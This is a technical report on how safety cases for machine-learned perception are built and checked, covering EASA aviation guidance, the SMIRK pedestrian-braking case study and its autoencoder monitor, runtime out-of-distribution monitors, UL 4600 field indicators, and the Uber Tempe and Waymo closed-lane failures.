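These bounds apply to a network that the developers chose without looking at the test data. If they test 100 networks and keep the best, a simple correction raises the 1.5 points to 2.1. EASA warns that if they use the test results to retrain the network, they may need a new test set.

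### From images to flight hours

A bound on errors per image still has to be converted into a failure rate per flight hour. At ten images a second, a two-minute approach produces 1,200 images. With an error rate of 0.0001 per image, about one approach in nine would include at least one error, if errors are independent. Most would be harmless, because the landing system's filter combines estimates over time and can smooth out an isolated mistake. But a solar farm would stay in view for many images and could cause errors that the filter would not smooth out. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore also measured how long errors persisted.

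The whole approach is a better unit for the safety argument. American guidance is more lenient for the smallest single-engine aeroplanes, tolerating about one hazardous failure in 100,000 flight hours. With one landing an hour, developers would need about 460,000 approaches without a hazardous error to show with 99% confidence that a system meets that limit. For a large aeroplane, where the limit is one in 10 million hours, they would need 46 million. The 18 approaches in Florida were a demonstration and could not supply such evidence, because even if all 18 had been perfect, the true failure rate could have been as high as 23% at the same confidence level.

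Counting images instead of approaches would understate the gap. Eighteen approaches can easily produce 10,000 images, and a developer who treated the images as independent would calculate a gap of 1.5 points, rather than the 36 points that result from counting each approach as one sample.

The bound also assumes that the images in use come from the same distribution as the test images. Suppose the network is wrong on 1% of clear images and 20% of hazy ones, and the test contains only clear images. With 10,000 samples, the bound puts the true error below 2.5%. If 20% of the images in use are hazy, the actual error is 4.8%. The calculation is correct only for clear images, and testing more of them would just make the developers more confident in the wrong figure. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a second joint study by EASA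 and Daedalean, therefore calls checking the input distribution an essential prerequisite for any guarantee on unseen data.

### What happened when researchers tried the methods

EASA commissioned a two-year project to find out which methods work in practice. Its final report, MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), comes from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They used three cases:

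- Transcribing air traffic controllers' instructions, with a target of at most 10% wrong words whatever the noise, accent or speed.
- Finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy.
- Replacing the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, with a network that reproduces them completely.

Whether a model meets its target can depend heavily on the measure used. If 5% of the photographs show damage, a model that never reports damage is 95% accurate. The consortium lists unsuitable measures, poor ways of dividing the data and models of the wrong complexity among the common mistakes it found. ACAS Xu is unusual because its tables are finite, so developers can in principle compare the network with every entry, whereas no such list exists for photographs or speech.

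The researchers identified more than 15 factors that affect the assessment of completeness and representativeness, and reviewed more than 80 references. They tried the most promising methods on small datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on the aviation cases. None of the methods isolated even a subset of the factors. They gave some useful results for tables and images, but not for numerical representations of speech. The consortium found the results encouraging overall, but concluded that no single tool is enough and that experts have to interpret the results.

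Principal component analysis, a method that EASA took from the project's interim report, shows why. It compresses the data into two or three dimensions so that people can look for empty areas in a plot. An empty area may mean that images are missing or that the combination cannot occur, and only someone who knows the subject can tell which. The plot is also based on differences among the existing images, so a dataset with no solar farms may not leave a gap in the plot.

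The findings on generalisation were also mixed. For some measures based on the size of a network's weights, better scores correlated with worse performance on new data. This seems a good reason to prefer bounds from independent test data. Researchers found these problems with full access to the models and data, and an EASA assessor would usually have less time. Assessing an applicant's claim that its data are complete will therefore still depend largely on expert judgement.

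### Inputs outside the domain

EASA expects developers to plan for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from the beginning. The model's requirements must cover monitoring the operational design domain (ODD), detecting OOD inputs and recording data. Later tests must include conditions at the edge of the ODD, such as fog, as well as OOD inputs and cases designed to mislead the model. Developers set the acceptable levels themselves.

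The landing system has functions that monitor the image, decide whether to show guidance and signal when the pilot should abandon the landing. This run-time monitoring can easily become the weakest part of the argument. If 1% of images are OOD, the monitor misses one in ten of them, and the network gets half of those wrong, the resulting error rate across all images is 0.0005, five times the 0.0001 that took 230 million samples to establish. In Balduzzi and colleagues' own tests, their OOD detector failed to flag some images.

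EASA also requires new evidence when a function is to be used in a new place. If an operator wants to use a function approved for one airport at another, the developers have to revisit the ODD, collect and check data for the new airport, and establish the generalisation bounds again. This requirement is sensible, but a solar farm built at the original airport would not trigger it.

Recordings from service might reveal situations missing from the training and test data. EASA suggests comparing the landing system's output with satellite positioning and the airport's radio guidance, and saving the cases where they disagree for no known reason. This comparison finds errors that neither the network nor its monitor detected. It is less useful during a GPS outage, when the camera would be most valuable, because one of the two references is gone. Avionics News (2023) reports that the FAA study considered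 the system as a backup for such an outage.

### Keeping learned models out of the most critical functions

EASA will at first limit models trained on labelled data to Level C or below, and models trained without labels to Level D. It says this is because there is little experience with the guidance in operation, and because nobody yet has a method for meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. EASA intends to revisit the limit. The limit matters for the landing camera because its failures can be hazardous, which normally calls for Level B on a large aeroplane, although Level C can be enough on the smallest single-engine ones.

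EASA's limit seems right on the present evidence. Critics of a sharp line between AI and classic systems, such as Nolte and colleagues, could object that it holds learned models to a stricter standard than other software, since nobody has measured a failure rate of one in a billion hours for conventional flight software either. But reviewers of conventional software can at least trace each requirement into the code, and they have no equally strong substitute for a neural network. Goodloe, a researcher at NASA, also thinks considerable basic research remains before developers can assure learned models as rigorously as safety-critical systems require.

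It also makes the remaining evidence easier to obtain, provided that pilots catch most errors. If pilots notice 99% of dangerously wrong guidance, the landing camera can give such guidance once in 1,000 approaches and still meet the limit of one hazardous failure in 100,000. Developers could demonstrate that error rate with about 4,600 error-free approaches. If pilots come to trust the display and notice only half of the errors, the number of approaches needed rises to 230,000.

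## SMIRK: a pedestrian braking system that checks for unfamiliar images

SMIRK is an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and works only in a driving simulator. Swedish researchers and engineers built it to demonstrate a complete safety case for a learned component, which they published with the code, data and test results. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* warns that nobody should ever use the system in a real vehicle. Its run-time monitor checks camera images for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, as EASA expects of aviation developers. The published results are detailed enough to compare the errors that the monitor prevents with those it causes.

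### From radar signal to emergency braking

The researchers kept the operational design domain (ODD) very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar detects an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds, SMIRK goes through four steps:

1. A neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
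2. If it finds one, the monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
3. Hand-written rules check that the result is plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not flying.
4. If the image passes every check, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The hazard analysis found two hazards. SMIRK can miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It can also brake for a harmless object such as a traffic cone, which could also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The researchers therefore use the monitor to prevent false braking. When the monitor rejects an image, SMIRK does not brake, and the human driver is the fallback.

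Unlike the stamping press, which stops for anything unfamiliar in its opening, SMIRK treats an unfamiliar appearance as a reason not to brake. This choice makes sense for traffic cones but is risky for people who look different from those in the training data.

### How AMLAS structures the safety case

SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine-learned components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. At each stage, developers collect evidence and fit it into a ready-made argument pattern, which breaks a claim into smaller claims until a document or test result supports each one.

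| AMLAS stage | Main evidence for SMIRK |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Descriptions of the system, the road and the two hazards |
| 2. Safety requirements | Numerical targets and a formal review of them |
| 3. Data | Three separate datasets and checks of their contents |
| 4. Learning | A record of design choices and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Tests by engineers who did not develop the model |
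| 6. Deployment | Tests of the whole system, a log of expected errors, and the monitor |

The top claim is that the pedestrian component meets its safety requirements within the ODD. A reviewer who doubts that SMIRK recognises children, for example, can follow the argument from this claim to the test results for children.

AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements given to the learned component are correct, because deriving them is part of the safety work on the whole vehicle. This leaves the same gap that Werling and colleagues found in ISO/PAS 8800. For SMIRK's main target, to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy, the researchers reused a figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance. They confirmed in simulation that the figure worked for SMIRK, but they give no calculation deriving it from an acceptable number of accidents.

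In the last stage, developers must also check during use that their assumptions still hold, and plan what to do if they do not. In one AMLAS example, a car with a pedestrian detector made for daylight measures the light level and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark.

### Eight pedestrians and five shapes

All of SMIRK's images come from the simulator. The researchers used eight human figures, including office workers, a child and a male construction worker. Each figure walks or runs through 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances, which makes 4,928 in total. As examples of unfamiliar objects, the researchers moved a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder across the road, in 20 scenarios each.

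The training set contained images of three of the adults and a few images of the cylinder. The internal tests used two other adults, the sphere and the cone. The final verification used a businesswoman, the child, the construction worker, the cube and the pyramid. This division is stricter than a random split because the detector has to recognise people who were not in its training data. The scenery is much less demanding, since hardly anything changes except the clouds.

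### How the autoencoder works

The monitor is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. Training adjusts the network's parameters until the rebuilt images closely match the originals. The code is too short to store every detail, so the network relies on patterns common in the training images and should rebuild images without those patterns poorly. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) illustrates this with a network trained on handwritten digits. When the network was tested on 10,000 new digits and one picture of a shoe, the rebuilt shoe differed most from its original.

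SMIRK checks each supposed pedestrian as follows:

1. It cuts out the box that the detector drew and stretches it to a standard shape.
2. The autoencoder compresses this picture to 1,024 numbers, about 3% of the original amount.
3. The autoencoder rebuilds the picture from those numbers.
4. SMIRK subtracts the rebuilt picture from the original, squares the difference at each pixel and takes the average. This is the reconstruction error.
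5. If the error is above 0.004, SMIRK rejects the object.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1. If every rebuilt pixel is off by 0.05, the error is 0.05², or 0.0025, and the picture passes. If every pixel is off by 0.1, the error is 0.01, and SMIRK rejects the picture.

The researchers set the threshold using images that included the cylinder, so that the number of rejected images roughly equalled the number of unfamiliar ones. They had first given the autoencoder the whole camera image. This worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone takes up so little of the picture that it barely affected the average error. Even with the cut-out box, the errors for cylinders and people overlapped at close range, so SMIRK uses the monitor only for objects at least 10 metres away. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it for the rest of the encounter.

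### What the monitor prevented and what it cost

The monitor succeeded by the researchers' own measure. Without it, the detector classified some cones, spheres and pyramids as pedestrians and exceeded the limit on false detections, but SMIRK rejected every shape in both test sets once the monitor was added. The researchers also tested the complete system in 38 scenarios chosen by pairwise testing. SMIRK never braked for a shape. It began braking at the first possible moment in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians and avoided a collision in 23 of them.

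The verification data also show the cost:

| Requirement | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections in at least 93% of images, within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians in at most 7% of images, within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections in at most 0.1% of images, within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in at most 3% of five-image sequences, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

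The monitor removed 307 false detections within 80 metres but also 2,762 correct ones, or about nine correct detections for every false one. About 97% of the verification images show a pedestrian, so the ratio would be better on a road where most objects are not pedestrians. But the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927.

The researchers concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, but this depends on which version of the last requirement is used. Their list of requirements allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences, but they apply a limit of 3% in their results. Under the 1% limit, the detector passes on its own and fails with the monitor.

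About 92% of the rejected pedestrian images appear to show the construction worker. Missed detections of men rose from 54 to 2,600, and he is the only man in the verification data. His work clothes are probably the reason, because the autoencoder had learned to rebuild images of two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. Road workers are among the pedestrians a braking system most needs to recognise, but SMIRK did brake for the worker in all four system tests that included him, so a rejected image does not always lead to a collision.

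The perfect result for shapes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the tests used hundreds of images but only four kinds of object that had played no part in setting the threshold. Even if the researchers had drawn these four at random from all the kinds of object that can appear on a road, four successes out of four would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a monitor that fails on half of those kinds.

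### Other kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor uses the confidence score that a network gives with each answer. SMIRK's detector already does this by ignoring any supposed pedestrian that scores below 0.448. This takes almost no extra computation, but it fails when the network gives a wrong answer a high score.

A second approach uses distance in feature space to apply the idea behind surprise adequacy while the system is running. The monitor raises an alarm when the network's internal response to a new image is far from its responses to the training images. This approach, too, misses unfamiliar features that the network ignores.

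An ensemble runs several separately trained networks on the same image and raises an alarm when they disagree. This takes more computing power and, like back-to-back testing, does not reveal errors that the networks share.

An uncertainty wrapper estimates how often a network errs in the current conditions, without changing the network. Engineers sort labelled test images into groups by conditions such as rain and darkness, then calculate an upper limit on the error rate for each group. If the network makes no errors on 300 independent images from dry days, the limit is 1% at 95% confidence. If it makes six errors on 300 images from rainy nights, the limit is about 4%. In use, the wrapper looks up the group for the current conditions, and the car can slow down if the limit is too high. A separate check determines whether the conditions are within the intended scope. Unlike most other monitors,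 the wrapper produces a number that engineers can use in a risk calculation. But the number reflects only the conditions the engineers chose to record, so if they left out lamp colour, it would not rise under a yellow street lamp.

Rule-based safety cages check conditions that engineers can write down, such as speed or position. Developers can verify these rules like ordinary software, so these cages are the easiest monitors to certify. They also need a fallback that is safe when the cage intervenes, which is why ISO/IEC TR 5469 treats supervision as part of the system's design. SMIRK's fallback requires an attentive driver, so it would not work in a driverless car.

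*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared three monitors on a network that finds runways in aerial images. The first checked whether the aircraft's position was within the ODD. The second compared four properties of each image, including brightness and the number of edges, with those of the training data. The third checked whether the network's internal features were within the range that correct detections had produced. The network made an error in 20.2% of the 2,212 test images.

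| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 20.5% | 23% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% |
| Internal features | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would catch the same percentage of errors as the percentage of images it rejected. Only the monitor of internal features did much better than that. This comparison is a little unfair to the position monitor, which is meant to enforce the ODD rather than predict errors. Together, the three monitors unnecessarily rejected 31% of all images, and the network was still wrong in 17.7% of the images they accepted.

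The monitor of image properties did much better when the researchers damaged the images. It caught every error under all three levels of added noise, but it did so by rejecting nearly every image. At the mildest level, the network was still correct on 68% of the images. Under a medium frost effect, the monitor caught only 16% of errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

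### One real alarm in 530

False alarms are a problem even for a monitor that seems accurate, because unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar frames but also raises an alarm for 5% of familiar ones. A million frames then contain 100 unfamiliar ones, of which the monitor catches 95. The other 999,900 frames produce 49,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

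95 / (95 + 49,995) ≈ 1/530.

At ten frames a second, a car processes 36,000 an hour, so its driver would get about 1,800 false alarms an hour and three or four real ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to wrongly flag only about one familiar frame in 10,500.

SMIRK avoids most of these alarms because it uses its monitor only when the radar has detected an object on a collision course and the network has classified it as a pedestrian. Other developers could do the same if their systems have a second sensor. This approach does not help with objects that the network misses, because the monitor never checks them.

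False alarms also matter more in these few encounters. About 40 frames remain four seconds before a collision. If a monitor had an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each frame, it would reject a real pedestrian at least once in 87% of encounters, and SMIRK's rule would then keep that pedestrian rejected. SMIRK starts to brake as soon as a frame passes every check, so wrong rejections are most dangerous in the first few frames.

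### Combining frames

Developers can reduce false alarms by combining several frames. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that is right in only 80% of frames, in a car that acts on the result from the majority of frames in a series. If the series has five frames and the errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time.

The same method works for alarms. Suppose the monitor divides the video into groups of five frames and raises an alarm only if at least three frames in a group look unfamiliar. If errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm falls from 5% per frame to 0.12% per group, which reduces false alarms from 1,800 an hour to about eight. The monitor would also catch 99.9% of unfamiliar objects that stay in view for the whole group. Grouping delays the alarm by up to half a second, during which a car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 metres.

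As with the stop-sign detector, however, errors tend to cluster in consecutive frames. If the false alarms come in runs of 20 frames, the 1,800 false alarms an hour form 90 separate events, and a majority vote removes hardly any of them. Unfamiliar frames also come in runs. If each unfamiliar object stays in view for 36 frames, the car meets one every ten hours and has 900 false events in that time.

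Combining frames, like the landing camera's filter, therefore smooths out isolated mistakes but not persistent ones. Developers can measure the benefit by counting false alarms per hour of continuous video instead of per image.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong answers, not by whether it rejects unfamiliar inputs. They brightened small photographs by increasing amounts and found that a network correctly classified 93.7% of the originals, 80.4% after moderate brightening and 37.9% after extreme brightening. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images might reject all the moderately brightened photographs, and so discard about four right answers for every wrong one. It would also accept all the originals, including the 6.3%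 that the network got wrong.

They then tested six monitors on two types of network and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Very good scores for detecting unfamiliar images could give a false impression of safety, and did not show which monitor was best at catching errors. Monitors improved when the researchers left out training images that the network had misclassified. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, also judges monitors by whether they reject wrong answers and accept right ones.

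Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) reply to this from safety engineering in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. They point out that a safety case applies only within the operational design domain (ODD), so a system needs to recognise when it has left that domain. In their example, a car developed for Europe might interpret a Chinese road sign correctly, but its makers would have no evidence that it can do so reliably.

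Counting wrong answers is the better test when developers have labelled images. SMIRK's monitor rejected all the shapes, but the problem with the construction worker appears only in the count of missed pedestrians. Nobody has labelled images of a truly unknown situation in advance, so unfamiliarity may be the only warning available, even though it is a poor guide to whether the answer is wrong.

### Who chooses the unfamiliar images

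Both ways of judging a monitor depend on test images that somebody selected. Guérin and colleagues note that no clear boundary separates familiar from unfamiliar images, so anyone who builds a test set must make subjective choices. For the unfamiliar images, researchers often use a second public dataset, images with added noise, or classes left out of the training. Asking people to pick out the unfamiliar images does not solve the problem, because an image that is hard for a person may not be hard for a network.

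Theoretical work suggests that no selection could be complete. A useful monitor has to accept some images that were not in the training data, or it would reject every new photograph of a pedestrian. An unfamiliar object can always look enough like the images the monitor accepts to be accepted too. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves that under some conditions no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that learning to detect them can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap.

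Monitors can still be useful despite these results. Fang notes that some of the conditions may not hold in practice and works out when learning is possible, while the 2025 paper shows that several impossible cases become possible under a weaker definition of learning. Developers who have tested a monitor on certain kinds of unfamiliar input, such as fog or simple shapes, can reasonably claim that it detects those kinds, but not that it detects all unfamiliar input.

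### Unfamiliar images that an autoencoder can rebuild

Autoencoders like SMIRK's can also fail to flag inputs that are far from the training data. Suppose every training example is a pair of equal numbers, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2). An autoencoder can compress each pair to a single number and rebuild it perfectly. If it receives (2, 3), it returns (2.5, 2.5), and the mean squared error of 0.25 shows that the pair is unusual. But it will also rebuild (100, 100) perfectly, although this pair is much further from the training data.

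Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that this happens in linear autoencoders and show by experiment that it can happen in more complex ones. They trained one on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then searched for an image that it could rebuild well but that looked like none of these digits. The one they found had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47, so any threshold that accepted the digits would also have accepted this image.

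The image came from a deliberate search, so the experiment does not show how often such images occur by chance. The problem did not appear in every network, and it sometimes disappeared after one round of training and returned after the next, so it is difficult to rule out with a single test. Bouman and Heskes recommend that developers at least search their own autoencoders for such images. SMIRK's developers could do this by generating pictures from random codes and checking which ones pass. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) still describes the conditions under which these detectors are reliable as insufficiently understood.

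### Vision-language models as monitors

A vision-language model is a network trained on large numbers of images and texts, so it may recognise an object that is missing from a car maker's own data. In October, *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) described a monitor that uses such a model to check a car's plans. The model receives a front-camera image with the planned path drawn on it. It avoids part of the problem with unfamiliar images because it directly estimates whether the path is safe instead of how unusual the scene looks.

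The model can be overconfident, so the researchers adjust its estimates with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the alarm threshold from labelled examples. Suppose developers have 99 examples of unsafe paths, each with a danger score from the model. They set the monitor to raise an alarm for any path that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest score. A new unsafe path is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the monitor has at most a 5% chance of missing it. Developers can choose this limit in advance, whereas SMIRK's threshold of 0.004 does not correspond to any particular rate of missed objects.

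Like EASA's generalisation bounds, the guarantee holds only if the examples come from the same distribution as the situations the system meets in use. Suppose 10% of unsafe paths on the road involve a kind of situation missing from the examples, and the monitor misses half of those. Its overall miss rate is then 9.5%, almost twice the guaranteed limit of 5%.

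## UL 4600 and two failures on public roads

A run-time monitor can miss a new kind of situation, so developers also need a way to find out after release if their safety case is wrong. UL 4600, the American standard for driverless vehicles, makes that process part of the safety case. UL published it on 1 April 2020, two years after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

UL's *Intent and key principles* lists the topics that developers must address in the safety case, including risk analysis, testing, data integrity and the vehicle's whole life cycle. "We're not standardizing the product," Philip Koopman, who led the drafting, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The 281-page standard prescribes no technology or pass mark.

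UL 4600 includes long lists of prompts to remind developers of hazards to consider. Its scope text, which GlobalSpec reproduces, describes these lists as non-exhaustive and the requirements as necessary "but possibly not sufficient". A developer can therefore work through every prompt and still miss a hazard, so UL relies on feedback from use to find what was overlooked.

### Safety performance indicators

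UL 4600 defines a safety performance indicator as a performance measure that relates specifically to safety. Koopman considers this too general in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), because companies tend to apply the label to measures that have nothing to do with safety. In the narrower definition, an indicator compares a measurement with a threshold to test a claim in the safety case. The makers of the stop-sign detector could write one like this:

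| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector completely misses fewer than one stop sign in 10,000 |
| Measurement | Stop signs on the map that a passing car did not detect |
| Threshold | More than ten misses in a week in which the fleet passes 100,000 mapped signs |
| Action | Cars slow down at every mapped sign, and the makers withdraw the claim until engineers have explained the misses |

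A detector twice as good as claimed will miss five signs in an average week and exceed the threshold by chance about once in 17 months. A detector three times worse than claimed will exceed it almost every week.

This indicator could reveal the problem with yellow street lamps, even though nobody had listed lamp colour as a condition. Three signs under such lamps, each passed once a night, would produce 21 misses a week. Engineers would see the same three signs in every report and could inspect them. The indicator would not work for temporary stop signs because the map does not include them.

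Missed signs rarely cause crashes, so their frequency is a leading indicator that can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. The number of collisions is closer to what people care about, but it is a lagging indicator, so it can reveal a problem only after harm has occurred.

The slides *ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020) list three questions for indicators: whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether field data look as expected. The last seems most useful for unknown situations, because engineers can notice that data look odd without knowing what to look for.

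Developers can also derive indicators systematically from the safety case. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) do this for an aircraft that taxis by itself, and use the measurements to revise the original risk assessment. Keeping a whole safety case up to date is harder. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues), the contributing experts wanted automated updates to keep pace with frequent software releases, but found that safety cases lack a standard structure that automated tools could use.

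### Why the rate of surprises is evidence

Each surprise that engineers treat as a fault to fix is also evidence about how many others remain. Suppose a safety case claims that the fleet will meet, on average, at most one new type of hazardous situation a month, and it meets six in the first month. If the claim were true, the probability of this would be at most about 0.06%. Even if the engineers fix all six within weeks, they should reject the claim and any estimate of residual risk that depends on it.

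The trend in new types of surprise matters too. If a fleet that drives the same distance every month meets ten new types, then five, then two, the engineers are probably reducing the number left to find. If it keeps meeting ten, the surprises may follow the heavy-tailed distribution Koopman describes, where fixing them one at a time hardly helps.

Waymo's experience with school buses shows how to use a rate, and how easily people can misread one. The company released faulty software on 20 August 2025, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). On 22 September, one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo found this event through field monitoring. A rising rate of such events led its engineers to the fault, and the company released new software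 on 5 November.

A year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. The update therefore did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The faulty software was in use for 11 weeks, and about a year passed between the update and the investigation. Even if the number of violations per week had halved, about 70% of them would have come after the update. To tell whether the update helped, investigators need the number of violations per mile or, better, per school bus encountered.

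### Field monitoring under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

Clause 13 of ISO 21448 covers field monitoring of the vehicle function, and clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers field monitoring of the AI system inside it. Under clause 14, makers re-evaluate the assurance argument periodically as well as after an incident. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) summarises the ISO/PAS 8800 life cycle as including run-time monitoring and continuous adaptation based on real-world data.

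If drivers reported that their cars failed to stop at a stop sign at night, the vehicle team would use clause 13 to decide whether the risk was still acceptable, and might restrict the function after dark. The AI team would use clause 14 to find the cause and correct the network.

The two ISO clauses fit together well, but neither gives a number at which a maker must act. A maker can follow them by collecting large amounts of data without deciding in advance which results would be a problem. UL 4600 doesn't give a number either, but its indicators connect each measurement to a claim, so a maker that exceeds its own threshold has to change something or explain why the claim still holds.

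### Tempe: 5.6 seconds

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, about 360 feet from the nearest crossing. This happened despite a safety driver in the car, as Coren (2018) recalled in *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars*, when California first allowed a company to test without one.

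The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash in a November 2019 report. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, and its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 110 metres away. After that, the system relied on lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | What the system classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
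|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

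Every time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of where she had been. She then appeared to be standing still, although she had been walking towards the car's lane throughout.

The car could still have stopped 1.5 seconds before impact. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 28 metres and had about 30. Instead, it planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, the system determined that this would not work, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency action because the system produced so many false alarms. After that second, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down. It hit her at 39 mph. If it had braked hard at 1.2 seconds, the impact speed would have been below 20 mph, assuming the brakes took effect immediately.

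The safety driver was the fallback, but the NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone, and gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of drivers.

### A gap in the specification and the data

Uber's system assigned possible goals to the objects it recognised, such as following the lane for a vehicle or bicycle. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for pedestrians who crossed the road away from a crossing.

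The training data probably had a gap, since more images of people pushing bicycles might have stopped the classification from changing. But even if the network had recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian in every frame, it would have passed the result to software that did not expect pedestrians to cross there, and more images could not have corrected that software. Adding the missing goal would not have been enough on its own either, because the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

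A hazard analysis based on accident statistics could have exposed the missing goal beforehand. UL has found that engineers tend to assume pedestrians never cross a highway, although about 18% of American pedestrian deaths happen on freeways and highways. Signs on the median in Tempe directed people to the crossing, so somebody had evidently expected them to cross at the median. The general case of pedestrians crossing such a road was therefore easy to find in advance.

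The particular case, a person with a bicycle seen from the side at night, was much harder to predict. A tester who listed ten things people push or carry, ten kinds of clothing, five angles and four levels of light would have 2,000 combinations and no reason to pick out this one.

An indicator that counted how often any object near the road changed classification within a few seconds could have revealed the problem without Uber having to guess the combination. Such changes usually harm nobody, so they would probably have appeared in the logs of many ordinary test drives. Back-to-back testing might also have helped. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic brake, which Uber switched off while its own system was driving. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, its brake avoided the collision in 17. If Uber had compared the two systems in simulated crossings before the crash,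 it could have found cases where only Volvo's brake reacted.

Counting collisions could only have led Uber to correct the design sooner. After the crash, Uber changed the system so that it kept an object's history when the classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and no longer waited one second before braking.

### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Knutsson, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*). Its cars first entered closed construction zones about five months later. The account of events up to June comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed. In the United States, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, which for Waymo is usually a software update.

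| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned closures in Phoenix, past signs that the ramps were closed |
| 20 April | Waymo starts reviewing the events, and then restricts freeway driving for a time |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Software update; freeway service starts to resume on 25 June |
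| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes; another update on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed off with cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 17 November | Waymo has paused freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall for closed lanes |

The June recall covered 3,871 cars. Waymo said the software either did not recognise the construction zone, prioritised avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. The update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and allowed remote staff to give more help.

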